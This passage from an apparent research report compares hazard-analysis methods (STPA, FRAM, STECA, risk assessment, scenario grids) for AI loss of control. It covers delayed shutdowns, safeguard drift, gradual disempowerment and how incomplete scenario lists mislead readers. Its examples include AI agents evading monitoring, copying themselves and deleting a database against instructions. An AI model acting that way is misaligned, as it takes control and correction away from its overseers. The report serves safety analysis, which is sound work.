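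Each of the five variables has "unknown" as one of its values, so the analysts must also consider cases in which the controller lacks information about whether the train has stopped. A similar table for an AI company would include the case in which the safety team doesn't know how many copies of an agent are running.

Chemical engineers used prompts of this kind before STPA. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines the parts of a plant with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, combining "more" with the flow in a pipe leads the team to ask what too much flow could do. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, adapted the technique to ethical hazards. They combined eight guide words, including "early", "never" and "opposite", with the functions and characteristics of an assistive robot.

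Five people tried this in a workshop. They didn't have time for the whole grid, but they identified two hazards missing from typical published lists. A robot might erode its user's confidence, or it might change what an activity means to the user. All five considered the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. The trial was very small and had no comparison group, and Menon and Rainer present it only as a proof of concept. It does suggest that a grid can be valuable for starting a discussion, even if nobody fills in every cell.

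HAZOP's guide words prompt more ideas than STPA's four types of unsafe control action, but STPA ties every answer to a named controller and a specific command. This makes it easier to work out who would have to act differently.

### Making gaps reviewable

The fourth step used to be much less systematic than the third. Thomas quotes a complaint that the procedure for finding unsafe control actions works well, while the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". His formal method begins by sorting the possible explanations into four classes:

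1. The controller has correct information and still acts unsafely.
2. The controller's information is wrong, missing or late.
3. The controller acts properly, but something goes wrong between the controller and the thing it controls.
4. The right command arrives, or no command does, but the controlled system behaves unsafely anyway.

Combining these four classes with the four types of unsafe control action gives 16 templates. Analysts fill in the controller, the command and the context for each. For a stop command that comes too late, class 1 covers a team that gets a prompt warning but waits. In class 2, the warning is late. In class 3, the team gives the order in time, but a slow chain of command delays it. In class 4, the order arrives in time, but the agent takes too long to stop.

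The "first failure" dimension in the earlier morphological example makes a similar division. A failure of detection belongs mostly in class 2, a failure of decision in class 1, and an inability to act in class 3 or 4. But Thomas's analysts ask the question separately for each command, so they have to identify who failed to detect or decide.

Analysts then ask why each broad scenario could happen, and have to consider causes in which nothing fails as well as broken parts. In one project, people who knew the system suggested several causes in under 15 minutes. Analysts can also look for solutions before they work out the details. For example, a second route for warnings might deal with many versions of class 2 at once.

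Thomas wanted a way to check a set of scenarios for gaps. A reviewer who sees three scenarios for a late stop, all about slow decisions, can ask why the other three classes are missing. With an unstructured list, it's harder to tell whether the analysts rejected an explanation or never thought of it.

According to Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), the method had been tested for eight years. He lists 14 evaluations, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and software, and reports that in every application the method found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. That is good evidence that the older lists were incomplete, but it doesn't show how much the new ones missed. Thomas also suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof would apply only to the loops in the diagram, so it would still depend on somebody drawing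 the right diagram. He admits that the method has more rules and takes longer to teach.

### First applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI company that uses a language model as a research assistant. The model can read sensitive code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis treats the company as the system and the public internet as outside it. Mylius lists six losses and mentions 18 hazards, then concentrates on one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the model sending sensitive data to outsiders.

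In one of the resulting scenarios, the shutdown mechanism works but the organisation delays using it. The security team detects an attempt to send code out of the company, but holds off because a shutdown would hurt important research. Mylius traces the delay to several causes: the company's commercial goals conflict with its security rules, the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the heads of research.

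Mylius compared the STPA results with a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). The results included causes that were not explicit in the sketch. This is a weak test, because the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends that AI companies run a small pilot and compare its results with their current lists.

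An obvious objection is that the analysis takes too much work for a fast-moving industry. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. A company can also save time by analyzing only the losses it considers most serious, but the coverage then depends even more on what people were already worried about. The 18 hazards have the same weakness, because Mylius assumed that an earlier threat model had supplied them.

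Barrett and colleagues took a more general approach. They drew one simple loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and asked how the AI's characteristics could weaken each part of it. They put the causes they found in a table for other analysts to use as guide words. A company can use the table to look for causes of an unsafe control action, and a regulator can use it to look for the effects of a particular characteristic of AI.

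Many of the causes lie with the people in charge. They may relax a safeguard after a quiet period that was only good luck. They may respond too slowly to a system that works much faster than they do. Or they may know they should take a system offline but be unwilling to, because the company's income or a public service depends on it. This last case is close to passive loss of control, which many of the earlier schemes had trouble describing but which can be described here as a control action that nobody gives.

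But the table covers only one kind of loop, and only while the system is operating. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet dealt with several interacting AI agents, AI that improves itself, or systems with no single controller. Their framework therefore doesn't cover the fifteen-year example in the previous section, in which many companies hand their purchasing and hiring to AI. They also leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than its controllers. They argue that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one could at least persuade designers not to build the system.

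Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that guarantees finding every hazard. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, a company can't be highly confident that it has missed nothing significant. These claims are compatible if a systematic method is necessary but not sufficient for that confidence.

### Three methods and one coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to the same case, an AI coding agent that a developer uses internally. They reconstructed a generic developer from laws, research and companies' published documents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm, and their findings depend heavily on that time limit.

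The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is designed for analysing plans. Analysts take a description of how an organisation is supposed to operate and check whether every control loop in it is complete. AI developers don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, reports on individual models and legislation. They turned it into a table of 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

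The public documents don't name anyone to carry out four of the 21 control actions: maintaining the policy on what the AI may access, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The documents are more specific about the safeguards themselves, but often don't identify who writes and updates the rules that a safeguard enforces. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have assigned these jobs without disclosing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gaps exist within the companies or only in the public record.

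They also report that a named officer can expand a model's use before an audit is complete, while nobody has a matching power to reduce it. This finding seems too strong as worded, because in their own table that officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. It holds better for the narrower case of pulling back a model already in use, since they list no one in the table with that power.

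For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much simpler structure with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. The first two control the agent, and the agent controls the company's code. The three have seven control actions between them, which makes 28 cells. Carlucci and colleagues filled 19 of these with 22 unsafe control actions. They then produced about 250 loss scenarios, with a language model writing the drafts, and condensed them into 35 general patterns.

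The unsafe control action they emphasise is a correct stop command that comes too late, after the AI has produced something harmful. One pattern behind it is procedural delay, where the safety team recognises the problem but the company's decision process takes too long. In another, the warning sits in a queue or gets lost among routine reports. In a third, automated systems pick up the harmful output before the command arrives. Testing the model on its own wouldn't reveal any of these, because they depend on how quickly the people and systems around it respond.

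Thomas's classes can be used to check this part of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop to patterns in classes 1, 2 and 4. They link it to none in class 3, in which the team decides in time but something delays the command. Yet one of their 35 patterns describes a command that is delayed because it has to pass through another controller. They link this pattern only to the case in which the team gives no stop command at all. It should probably be linked to the late stop as well, which a reader can see from the published table without inside knowledge of the company.

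### Drift without a failed part

The third method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts describe a system as a set of activities, such as writing code or reviewing it, and trace how the output of each affects the others. They then ask what happens if several activities vary at once, each within its normal range. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities. A developer works with the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide what to accept, and monitors look for suspicious behaviour. In the background, other staff provide the computing infrastructure and set the rules.

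In the pattern called correlated control drift, safeguards weaken over weeks and months without anything breaking. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, and the exceptions accumulate. Someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent produces more and more code, but the company doesn't change its review requirements. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and the tedium of false alarms, so the safeguards weaken together. If a company relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses, both may now miss the same problem.

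They describe three other patterns. A company may upgrade its model overnight while its monitors are still set up for the old one. The agent's earlier code may gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

STECA was the only one of the three methods that showed which jobs had no publicly named owner, because the other two analyses took the organisation's structure as given. STPA identified individual commands that could come too late, and FRAM showed how one team's rules could weaken four activities at the same time. STPA also covers some drift. The 35 STPA patterns include people getting used to warning signs and placing too much trust in a system that has worked well so far, and the STPA chapter of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer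 World* has a section on how controls degrade over time. FRAM mainly adds the connection between the changes.

The STECA analysis suggests that nobody may be responsible for updating the rules. If so, exceptions are more likely to pile up in the way the FRAM analysis describes. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel.

They dropped two of the patterns they first developed with FRAM. One, about information leaking as a side effect, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Reporting these rejections is useful because lists of scenarios rarely include them.

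FRAM also has two limits. First, analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are meant to work, so they can't confirm that the drift is happening at any company. Second, the method assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An AI that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption, so FRAM is better suited to slow, passive loss of control than to the active kind.

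A company's published safety framework can't show whether its safeguards still work as well as they did a year ago. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to require companies to regularly report figures such as the time between an alert and a response, the age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Because some details could help an attacker, they suggest giving the full data only to an auditor and publishing summaries.

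### Different analysts, different diagrams

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. A comparison with Mylius's study, which also concerns an AI agent inside the company that developed it, supports this. Mylius's structure has 13 entities inside the company, while Carlucci and colleagues' STPA has three controllers and a codebase. Mylius mentions 18 hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues list eight. Each study has six losses, but only four match. Only Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of human control over the company's systems.

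The two studies also fill in the grid differently. Mylius gives an example of a shutdown that lasts too long, whereas Carlucci and colleagues leave the duration column empty for all seven control actions. Analysts normally apply that column only to commands that continue over time. An analyst can describe stopping an agent as a single act or as the start of a pause, and that choice determines whether they consider a restart that comes too soon. Some of the differences between the studies are deliberate, because the studies had different purposes, but they still show how much an analyst decides before the systematic part begins.

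Both studies draw the system boundary around the company. Carlucci and colleagues chose this boundary because society has different stakeholders and losses, and they thought mixing the company and societal levels would make the analysis too diffuse. A scenario can therefore end with the company losing control of its own code, and they only note what might follow for everyone else. This boundary excludes catastrophes that begin with a customer or with interactions between several companies' systems.

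STPA doesn't require such a narrow boundary. Mylius suggests including regulators and the companies that provide computing power, since they may be able to affect the outcome of an incident. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies the method to algorithms in government, with help from participants. In its example, a city uses an algorithm to decide who is eligible for welfare. The loss is that someone is wrongly denied benefits, and the control structure includes the wider arrangements for governing the algorithm. In one scenario, a human check breaks down because the staff are under pressure. Such a diagram could include the public, although it would be much harder to draw for the whole AI industry than for one city.

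A diagram also can't show much about what happens inside the AI, which is usually drawn as a single box. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, addresses this by replacing part of the analysis with experiments. Analysts still define losses and hazards, but they look for loss scenarios by testing a trained agent, then retrain it to address what they find. Experiments can reveal behaviour that nobody would have deduced from a diagram, but they are less useful for finding problems such as a director taking too long to approve a shutdown.

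### Scanning a list of aspects

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system's characteristics instead of its controllers. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and engineers later adopted it for nuclear power. For AI, assessors work through a taxonomy of "aspects": what the system can do, what it knows about, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they look for related hazards and trace how these could lead to harm.

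This method resembles the lists of capabilities and surroundings in the EU code, but adds a procedure for using them. It also goes further than the two company studies, because assessors follow each pathway into society. Its disadvantage is that it directs assessors to aspects rather than decisions. An assessor might note that a system can write software and has access to a company's servers without asking who is supposed to stop it or how long that would take.

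The larger disagreement is about whether to quantify risk. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity, for example to the nearest factor of ten, and to record their reasons. A software tool then combines the results into a report card. Carlucci and colleagues refuse even to rank their hazards, because without data on how often things go wrong, any estimate would look better founded than it is. They also reject the step-by-step estimates that analysts make for cyberattacks, because loss of control has no established list of steps and no catastrophic cases to count.

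Giving a probability band is more honest than giving an exact probability, and a company with more hazards than it can deal with has to rank them somehow. But a wide band doesn't help much if the assessors have no evidence for where to put it. The report card also can't include risks that nobody has identified. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety and recommend a generous margin for unknown unknowns, but assessors would have to choose its size without knowing which risks it needs to cover.

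## How the choice of dimensions hides possibilities

The analysts' most important decision in building the 162-configuration table was their choice of five dimensions with 14 values between them, which they made before judging any pairs of values. Every scenario they could write was a combination of those values, so even a table filled in without mistakes could leave out much of what might happen.

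### One missing value

The table allows a loss of control to take days, months or years. But an AI agent that manages a company's passwords could set off an alarm and, within four minutes, lock out everyone who could respond. No configuration in the table describes this. If the group adds "minutes" as a fourth value for speed, the table grows to 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 216 configurations. The group had filled in all 162 configurations of the original table and still missed a quarter of the larger one.

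If a dimension has v values and the analysts have overlooked one more, the missing share of the larger grid is 1/(v + 1). Omissions are therefore most costly in the smallest dimensions. Route has only two values, active and passive, and neither fits a person who hands over control on purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers possible. Adding "deliberate" gives 243 configurations, a third of them new. A few small oversights can outweigh everything the group did list:

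| Overlooked values | Configurations in the larger grid | Missing from the original |
|---|---|---|
| "minutes" | 216 | 54 (25%) |
| "deliberate" | 243 | 81 (33%) |
| both of these | 324 | 162 (50%) |
| one value in every dimension | 768 | 606 (79%) |

These percentages don't measure how likely or important the missing cases are, and some of the new configurations would fail the consistency check. The group ruled out passive loss within days and would surely rule it out within minutes, so 27 of the 54 configurations that "minutes" adds would pass, all of them active. If the overlooked speed had been "decades" instead, 45 of the 54 would pass, including 18 passive ones.

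### A missing dimension

A missing dimension is harder to notice than a missing value, because every case still has a place in the table, only with less detail. Suppose the group adds a "fallback" dimension for whether people could keep essential services going fully, partly or not at all without the AI. The table grows from 162 configurations to 486, because each original configuration covered three different situations. Anyone who wrote up the original table had to picture one of the three each time, probably without thinking about it. If they always pictured staff who could take over by hand, they described 162 of the 486 configurations and missed the other two-thirds.

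A chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) argues that accounts of global volcanic risk focus too much on how explosive an eruption would be. A fairly weak eruption near a manufacturing or transport bottleneck could do worldwide harm, but an analyst who sorts volcanoes by explosivity alone would class it as a minor threat. An analyst who sorts AI systems by capability could likewise underrate a mediocre scheduling program that every hospital in a country depends on.

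Another chapter in the anthology, "Governing Boring Apocalypses" by Liu, Lauta and Maas, gives a general framework for such cases. As Beard and Hobson summarise it, the chapter rejects an approach centred on hazards and also considers vulnerabilities and exposures. Vulnerabilities are features that make humanity, and the systems people rely on, easy to harm. Exposures are the ways hazards and vulnerabilities come into contact. When the coding agent deleted a company's database, its disregard for instructions was the hazard and its access to live records was the exposure. A company with no backups would have been far more vulnerable to the same agent.

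Most of the dimensions in the example table describe the hazard. "Place" covers some of the exposure, but no dimension covered vulnerability until the group added "fallback". Lists that start from a model's capabilities tend to have the same gap. Filling it also gives planners more ways to prepare, since a company can keep backups without knowing which agent will go wrong.

### Coarse values and loaded questions

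An analyst who writes a scenario for "days" will probably imagine staff holding meetings and calling in a specialist, even if that entry in the table also covers anything shorter, including the four-minute lockout. A plan based on that scenario is useless to people who have four minutes. "Different systems interacting" is just as broad, since it covers both two agents in one office and millions of agents across an economy.

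Some dimensions exclude cases because of what they assume. "First failure" assumes that somebody had the job of noticing, deciding or acting. Asking which actor is responsible assumes that there is one. Suppose many manufacturers use AI agents to buy parts, and a rumour of a shortage leads each agent to order a little early. Ordering early is sensible for each company, but together the orders empty the warehouses and cause a real shortage. An analyst who has to name the responsible actor might pick the agent that ordered first, which would turn the scenario into one about a single faulty agent.

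Two of Chin's seven dimensions help with this problem. "Polarity" separates harms caused by one agent from harms that arise between several agents and that nobody can trace to just one. "Linearity" draws on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which small failures in a complex, tightly connected system interact to cause a catastrophe, even though each part seems to work as intended. Chin also matches the values with safety measures, such as traditional risk management for linear risks and STPA for non-linear ones, so an analyst who wrongly blames a single agent may also choose the wrong method. Chin's dimension for the responsible entity still offers only humans, AI or both, so adding a value such as "nobody in particular" would help.

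### Exclusions that were wrong

The consistency check removes combinations that contradict the analysts' beliefs, so a false belief can remove a real possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists several ways in which experts have overlooked paths to disaster, and two of them would have looked like contradictions in a table. The designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama meant its five emergency cooling systems to be independent, but a single fire damaged all five because their electrical cables ran too close together. An analyst who trusted the design would have ruled out the pair "independent cooling systems" and "all damaged at once". Dams and levees make floods rarer, but people then feel safe and build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can end up higher than before. The pair "better protection" and "higher losses" would look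 inconsistent to an analyst who didn't know about this effect.

Analysts could make the same mistakes about AI. A group might mark "strong monitoring" and "nobody notices for months" as incompatible, although both could be true. Staff may trust the monitor, as people trust a levee, and stop reading the logs. The monitor and the agent might also be copies of the same model and miss the same things.

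Wrong exclusions are easy to overlook because readers usually see only the configurations that were kept. One precaution is to allow an X only for logical contradictions. Both of the group's exclusions were empirical, so this rule would bring back all 162 configurations. The group would have more to read, but it would no longer depend on guesses about how quickly people come to rely on AI.

### Familiar stories and shared reading

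If the group used clustering to turn its 117 surviving configurations into four narratives, each narrative would represent about 29 of them. The group would assign an unusual configuration to the nearest cluster and describe only what is typical of that cluster. A general story about dependence on AI would probably replace the case of the developer whose AI agents write, review and report on each other's work.

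Some stories also come to mind more easily than others. Beard and Hobson compare modern ideas of catastrophe with the ancient flood myth, in which an outside force sends a single disaster because of human failings, and one man who has been warned builds a boat. They see a similar pattern in the idea of a hastily built AI that is indifferent to human values and eliminates people. Slow processes that arise within society, with nobody to blame, are "not such good stories", they write. This is an interpretation, and they don't measure the effect. They add that an idea isn't wrong just because it resembles a myth.

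The academic literature may narrow the choice of dimensions further. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many defined AI by comparison with humans, often as a competitor, while few considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or what people might do in response. Analysts who take their dimensions from these papers will tend to describe the AI in detail but say very little about the society around it.

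The review probably overstates the imbalance. Its search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which favour papers about a system that escapes. The review also excluded blogs and books. Bareis and colleagues ran the search in September 2024, before some of the best-known work on slow loss of control appeared.

### A car that won't start

An experiment published in 1978 by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein suggests that readers of an incomplete list mostly don't allow for what it leaves out. The researchers showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

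Slovic and colleagues give these average answers, here as percentages:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
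| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

The removed causes still occur, so their shares should have moved to "all other problems". In the first pruned tree, that branch should have risen to 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8 per cent, but the students gave it 14.0. In the second, it should have risen to 61.1 per cent, but they gave it 22.7. These expected figures are based on the full-tree group's answers, because the experiment didn't use records of real breakdowns.

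The first group answered almost as if they had ignored the missing branches. Rescaling the four remaining figures from the full tree to add up to 100 gives 43.2 per cent for the battery, exactly that group's average, and 12.8 per cent for "all other problems". The second group allowed somewhat more for the missing branches.

The instructions had told the students that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. A similar warning at the end of a report on AI scenarios may therefore do little good. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. If the same is true of AI, leaving out passive loss of control could make readers underestimate the total danger as well as that part of it.

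Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, also took part. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0 per cent. Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and gave that category 21.5 per cent, but it should have been 44.1 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students who saw the same tree moved about 16 per cent. The groups were small, but a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* had a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were less biased than those who knew less, though they still didn't adjust fully.

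### Why wording and division matter

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may find it hard to think of causes the tree leaves out (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count some missing causes under the remaining branches (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation. If availability is the problem, analysts can ask readers to write down their own causes before showing them the list. That would help less if readers trust the list, as they may well do when a government publishes it.

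Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) describes a more general pattern, in which people tend to judge an event more likely when its description spells out some of the ways it could happen. Their estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to about 100 per cent, so the answers look consistent. Experts estimating the chances of active and passive loss could therefore give consistent figures that depend on which of the two someone had described in detail.

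Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples of a category could lower how likely people judge it to be, instead of raising it. A report that illustrates accidental loss of control with a cosmic ray striking a computer chip might therefore make accidents seem less likely than if it gave no example.

The number of classes also affects probability estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people lean towards giving every listed class the same probability. If a survey listed one active and one passive route to loss of control, respondents would start near 50 per cent for each, but splitting the active route into three would move the starting point for the passive route to near 25 per cent. Greater knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen concluded that earlier explanations couldn't fully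 account for the fault-tree result.

### What a sudden takeover leaves out

Much of the writing on existential risk from AI has assumed a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of AI-generated fraud and propaganda might destroy trust in banks and elections, so that an ordinary financial scare causes both to fail.

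An analyst can exclude this case before drawing any table. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, not a combination of events whose total effect is bad. Researchers also tend to separate existential risks from social ones by their scope and severity. If an analyst then discards the social risks as too small, the table will omit the risks that accumulate.

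The case fits the example table badly too, because the table allows only one value for speed, while the damage builds up over years and the collapse may take days. Such a collapse also needn't involve loss of control in the usual sense, since people might still be able to switch off every AI system involved.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of control more directly. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

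If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. Even if AI systems never coordinate a bid for power, people might lose influence while staying rich, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and other necessities.

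A list of takeovers cannot include this argument. The example table does have a suitable configuration (passive, public product, different systems interacting, years, decision), but it leaves out the most important part, Kulveit and colleagues' claim that a loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others worse. Suppose the group adds a dimension for where people lose influence, with the values economy, culture and state. Each of the resulting 486 configurations contains only one area, so none can express the claim. Allowing any combination of areas gives seven options and 1,134 configurations, of which 648 involve more than one area. Even those would only list the areas, without showing how one loss causes another.

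The gradual accounts also have gaps. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they might fail to. But resistance could also partly succeed, for example if one country kept AI out of government while its neighbours did not.

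Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before any such system exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A government might hand its missile warning system to an unreliable AI because it believes a rival is about to do so. To include such cases, the group would need another dimension for how people react.

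### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford discusses a general version of this problem, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This is reliable only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. He thinks these failures give us reason to doubt some of today's fundamental theories.

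A list of scenarios can be useful without containing the one that comes true, so Stanford's argument doesn't make such lists worthless. But it applies fully when a company argues that its model is safe because the company has examined every way the model could cause harm and ruled each one out, since that conclusion depends on the list being complete.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), consider how people should change their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities. One proposed rule is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Suppose the group judges active loss twice as likely as passive loss, then thinks of deliberate loss and gives it a probability of 25 per cent. Under this rule, active loss falls from about 67 to 50 per cent and passive loss from about 33 to 25 per cent.

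Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule doesn't hold in general, because a new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Adding the fallback dimension could have this effect. If the group asks whether people could manage without AI, it may realise that many services have already lost their trained staff. Passive loss would then look more likely relative to active loss. Overlooking a dimension can therefore distort the probabilities analysts assign to the scenarios they did include.

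### Are written grids easier to correct?

Supporters of systematic methods can reply that a grid at least makes its assumptions visible. Someone who writes a story about an AI takeover may never have considered that it could happen faster or slower, and readers have no list of alternatives to compare the story with.

Publishing the table is a good defence against missing values and wrong exclusions, because readers can go down a column and ask what else belongs there, or look at an X and ask for the reason. It is a much weaker defence against missing dimensions, because nothing in the table shows where one should be. Coarse values are also hard to spot, since they appear to cover the case. Publishing only a few clustered narratives loses most of the benefit.

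Prose can also be explicit. Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six numbered claims, which critics can dispute one at a time, and Jedlička criticised their assumptions without a grid. Both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh found their alternatives by questioning an assumption that many earlier scenarios shared, not by checking the cells of someone else's table.

A tidy table may make omissions harder to notice, if its readers behave like the students with the pruned fault tree. Analysts could reduce this risk by asking people from other fields to propose their own dimensions before seeing the table. They could then compare the two sets and investigate any dimension that appears in only one.

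## Estimating how much a scenario set misses

When two groups choose their dimensions separately, any dimension that only one group lists is one the other missed. The overlap between their lists can also help them estimate how much both have missed. Within a single grid, analysts can count exactly which combinations of values their scenarios include, so they don't need an estimate. Any estimate of the possibilities outside the grid depends on assumptions about how people come up with scenarios.

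### Covering every pair of values

Most programs have too many combinations of settings to test them all, so software testers measure how much a smaller set of tests covers. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines total t-way coverage as the proportion of valid t-way combinations of values that appear in a set. Here t is the number of dimensions considered at once, so 2-way coverage concerns pairs of values. This differs from the "coverage" that defence planners calculate in scenario discovery.

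The loss-of-control table from the section on morphological analysis has 78 pairs of values, and the group ruled out two of them, leaving 76. A scenario with five values contains ten pairs. Two such scenarios appear earlier in this report, one about a coding agent that copies itself and one about a developer whose AI agents review each other's work. Both contain the pair "internal use" and "months", so together they include 19 different pairs, or 25 per cent of the 76.

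Full 2-way coverage requires at least nine scenarios, because place and speed alone form nine pairs and each scenario can contain only one of them. These nine are enough:

| No. | Route | Place | Agency | Speed | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | internal use | many copies | days | detection |
| 2 | passive | internal use | different systems interacting | months | decision |
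| 3 | passive | internal use | one system | years | ability to act |
| 4 | active | public product | different systems interacting | days | ability to act |
| 5 | passive | public product | one system | months | detection |
| 6 | passive | public product | many copies | years | decision |
| 7 | active | leaked copy | one system | days | decision |
| 8 | active | leaked copy | many copies | months | ability to act |
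| 9 | active | leaked copy | different systems interacting | years | detection |

The set can be checked by counting the pairs of values it contains. For any two of the last four columns, all nine pairs of values appear exactly once. There are six ways to choose two columns, which gives 54 pairs. "Active" appears with all 12 values in those columns. "Passive" appears with only ten, because the group had ruled out pairing it with "leaked copy" or "days". That adds 22 pairs, for a total of 76.

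If the group had ruled nothing out, it would have needed ten scenarios to include all 78 pairs. Nine would be too few because each of the 12 values would appear in exactly three scenarios, and at least one of those three would have to be active and at least one passive. No split of the nine between the two routes achieves this for all 12 values.

Nine scenarios are far easier to write than 117, but they leave out most of the larger combinations. They contain 90 of the 199 permitted triples, so their 3-way coverage is 45 per cent. One missing triple is "public product", "different systems interacting" and "years". Each pair within it appears in scenario 4, 6 or 9, but no scenario has all three elements. The set therefore omits the configuration that comes closest to gradual disempowerment. The group could include it by swapping "many copies" and "different systems interacting" throughout the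 table. This would keep every pair but lose the scenario of the developer whose agents review each other's work.

The same arithmetic limits how many pairs a published scenario set can cover. A scenario in Kilian and colleagues' grid has 14 values, so it contains 91 pairs. Their four futures could include at most 364 of the grid's 981 pairs, or 37 per cent, even if each future fixed a value for every dimension. The UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 could include at most 75 of 375 pairs, or 20 per cent. Neither team was trying to cover every pair, but readers who know these figures are less likely to mistake a few vivid futures for the full range.

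### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Testers accept partial coverage because few software failures seem to depend on many variables at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected studies of six kinds of system. For each number of interacting variables, the table gives the percentage of failures that this many or fewer could trigger.

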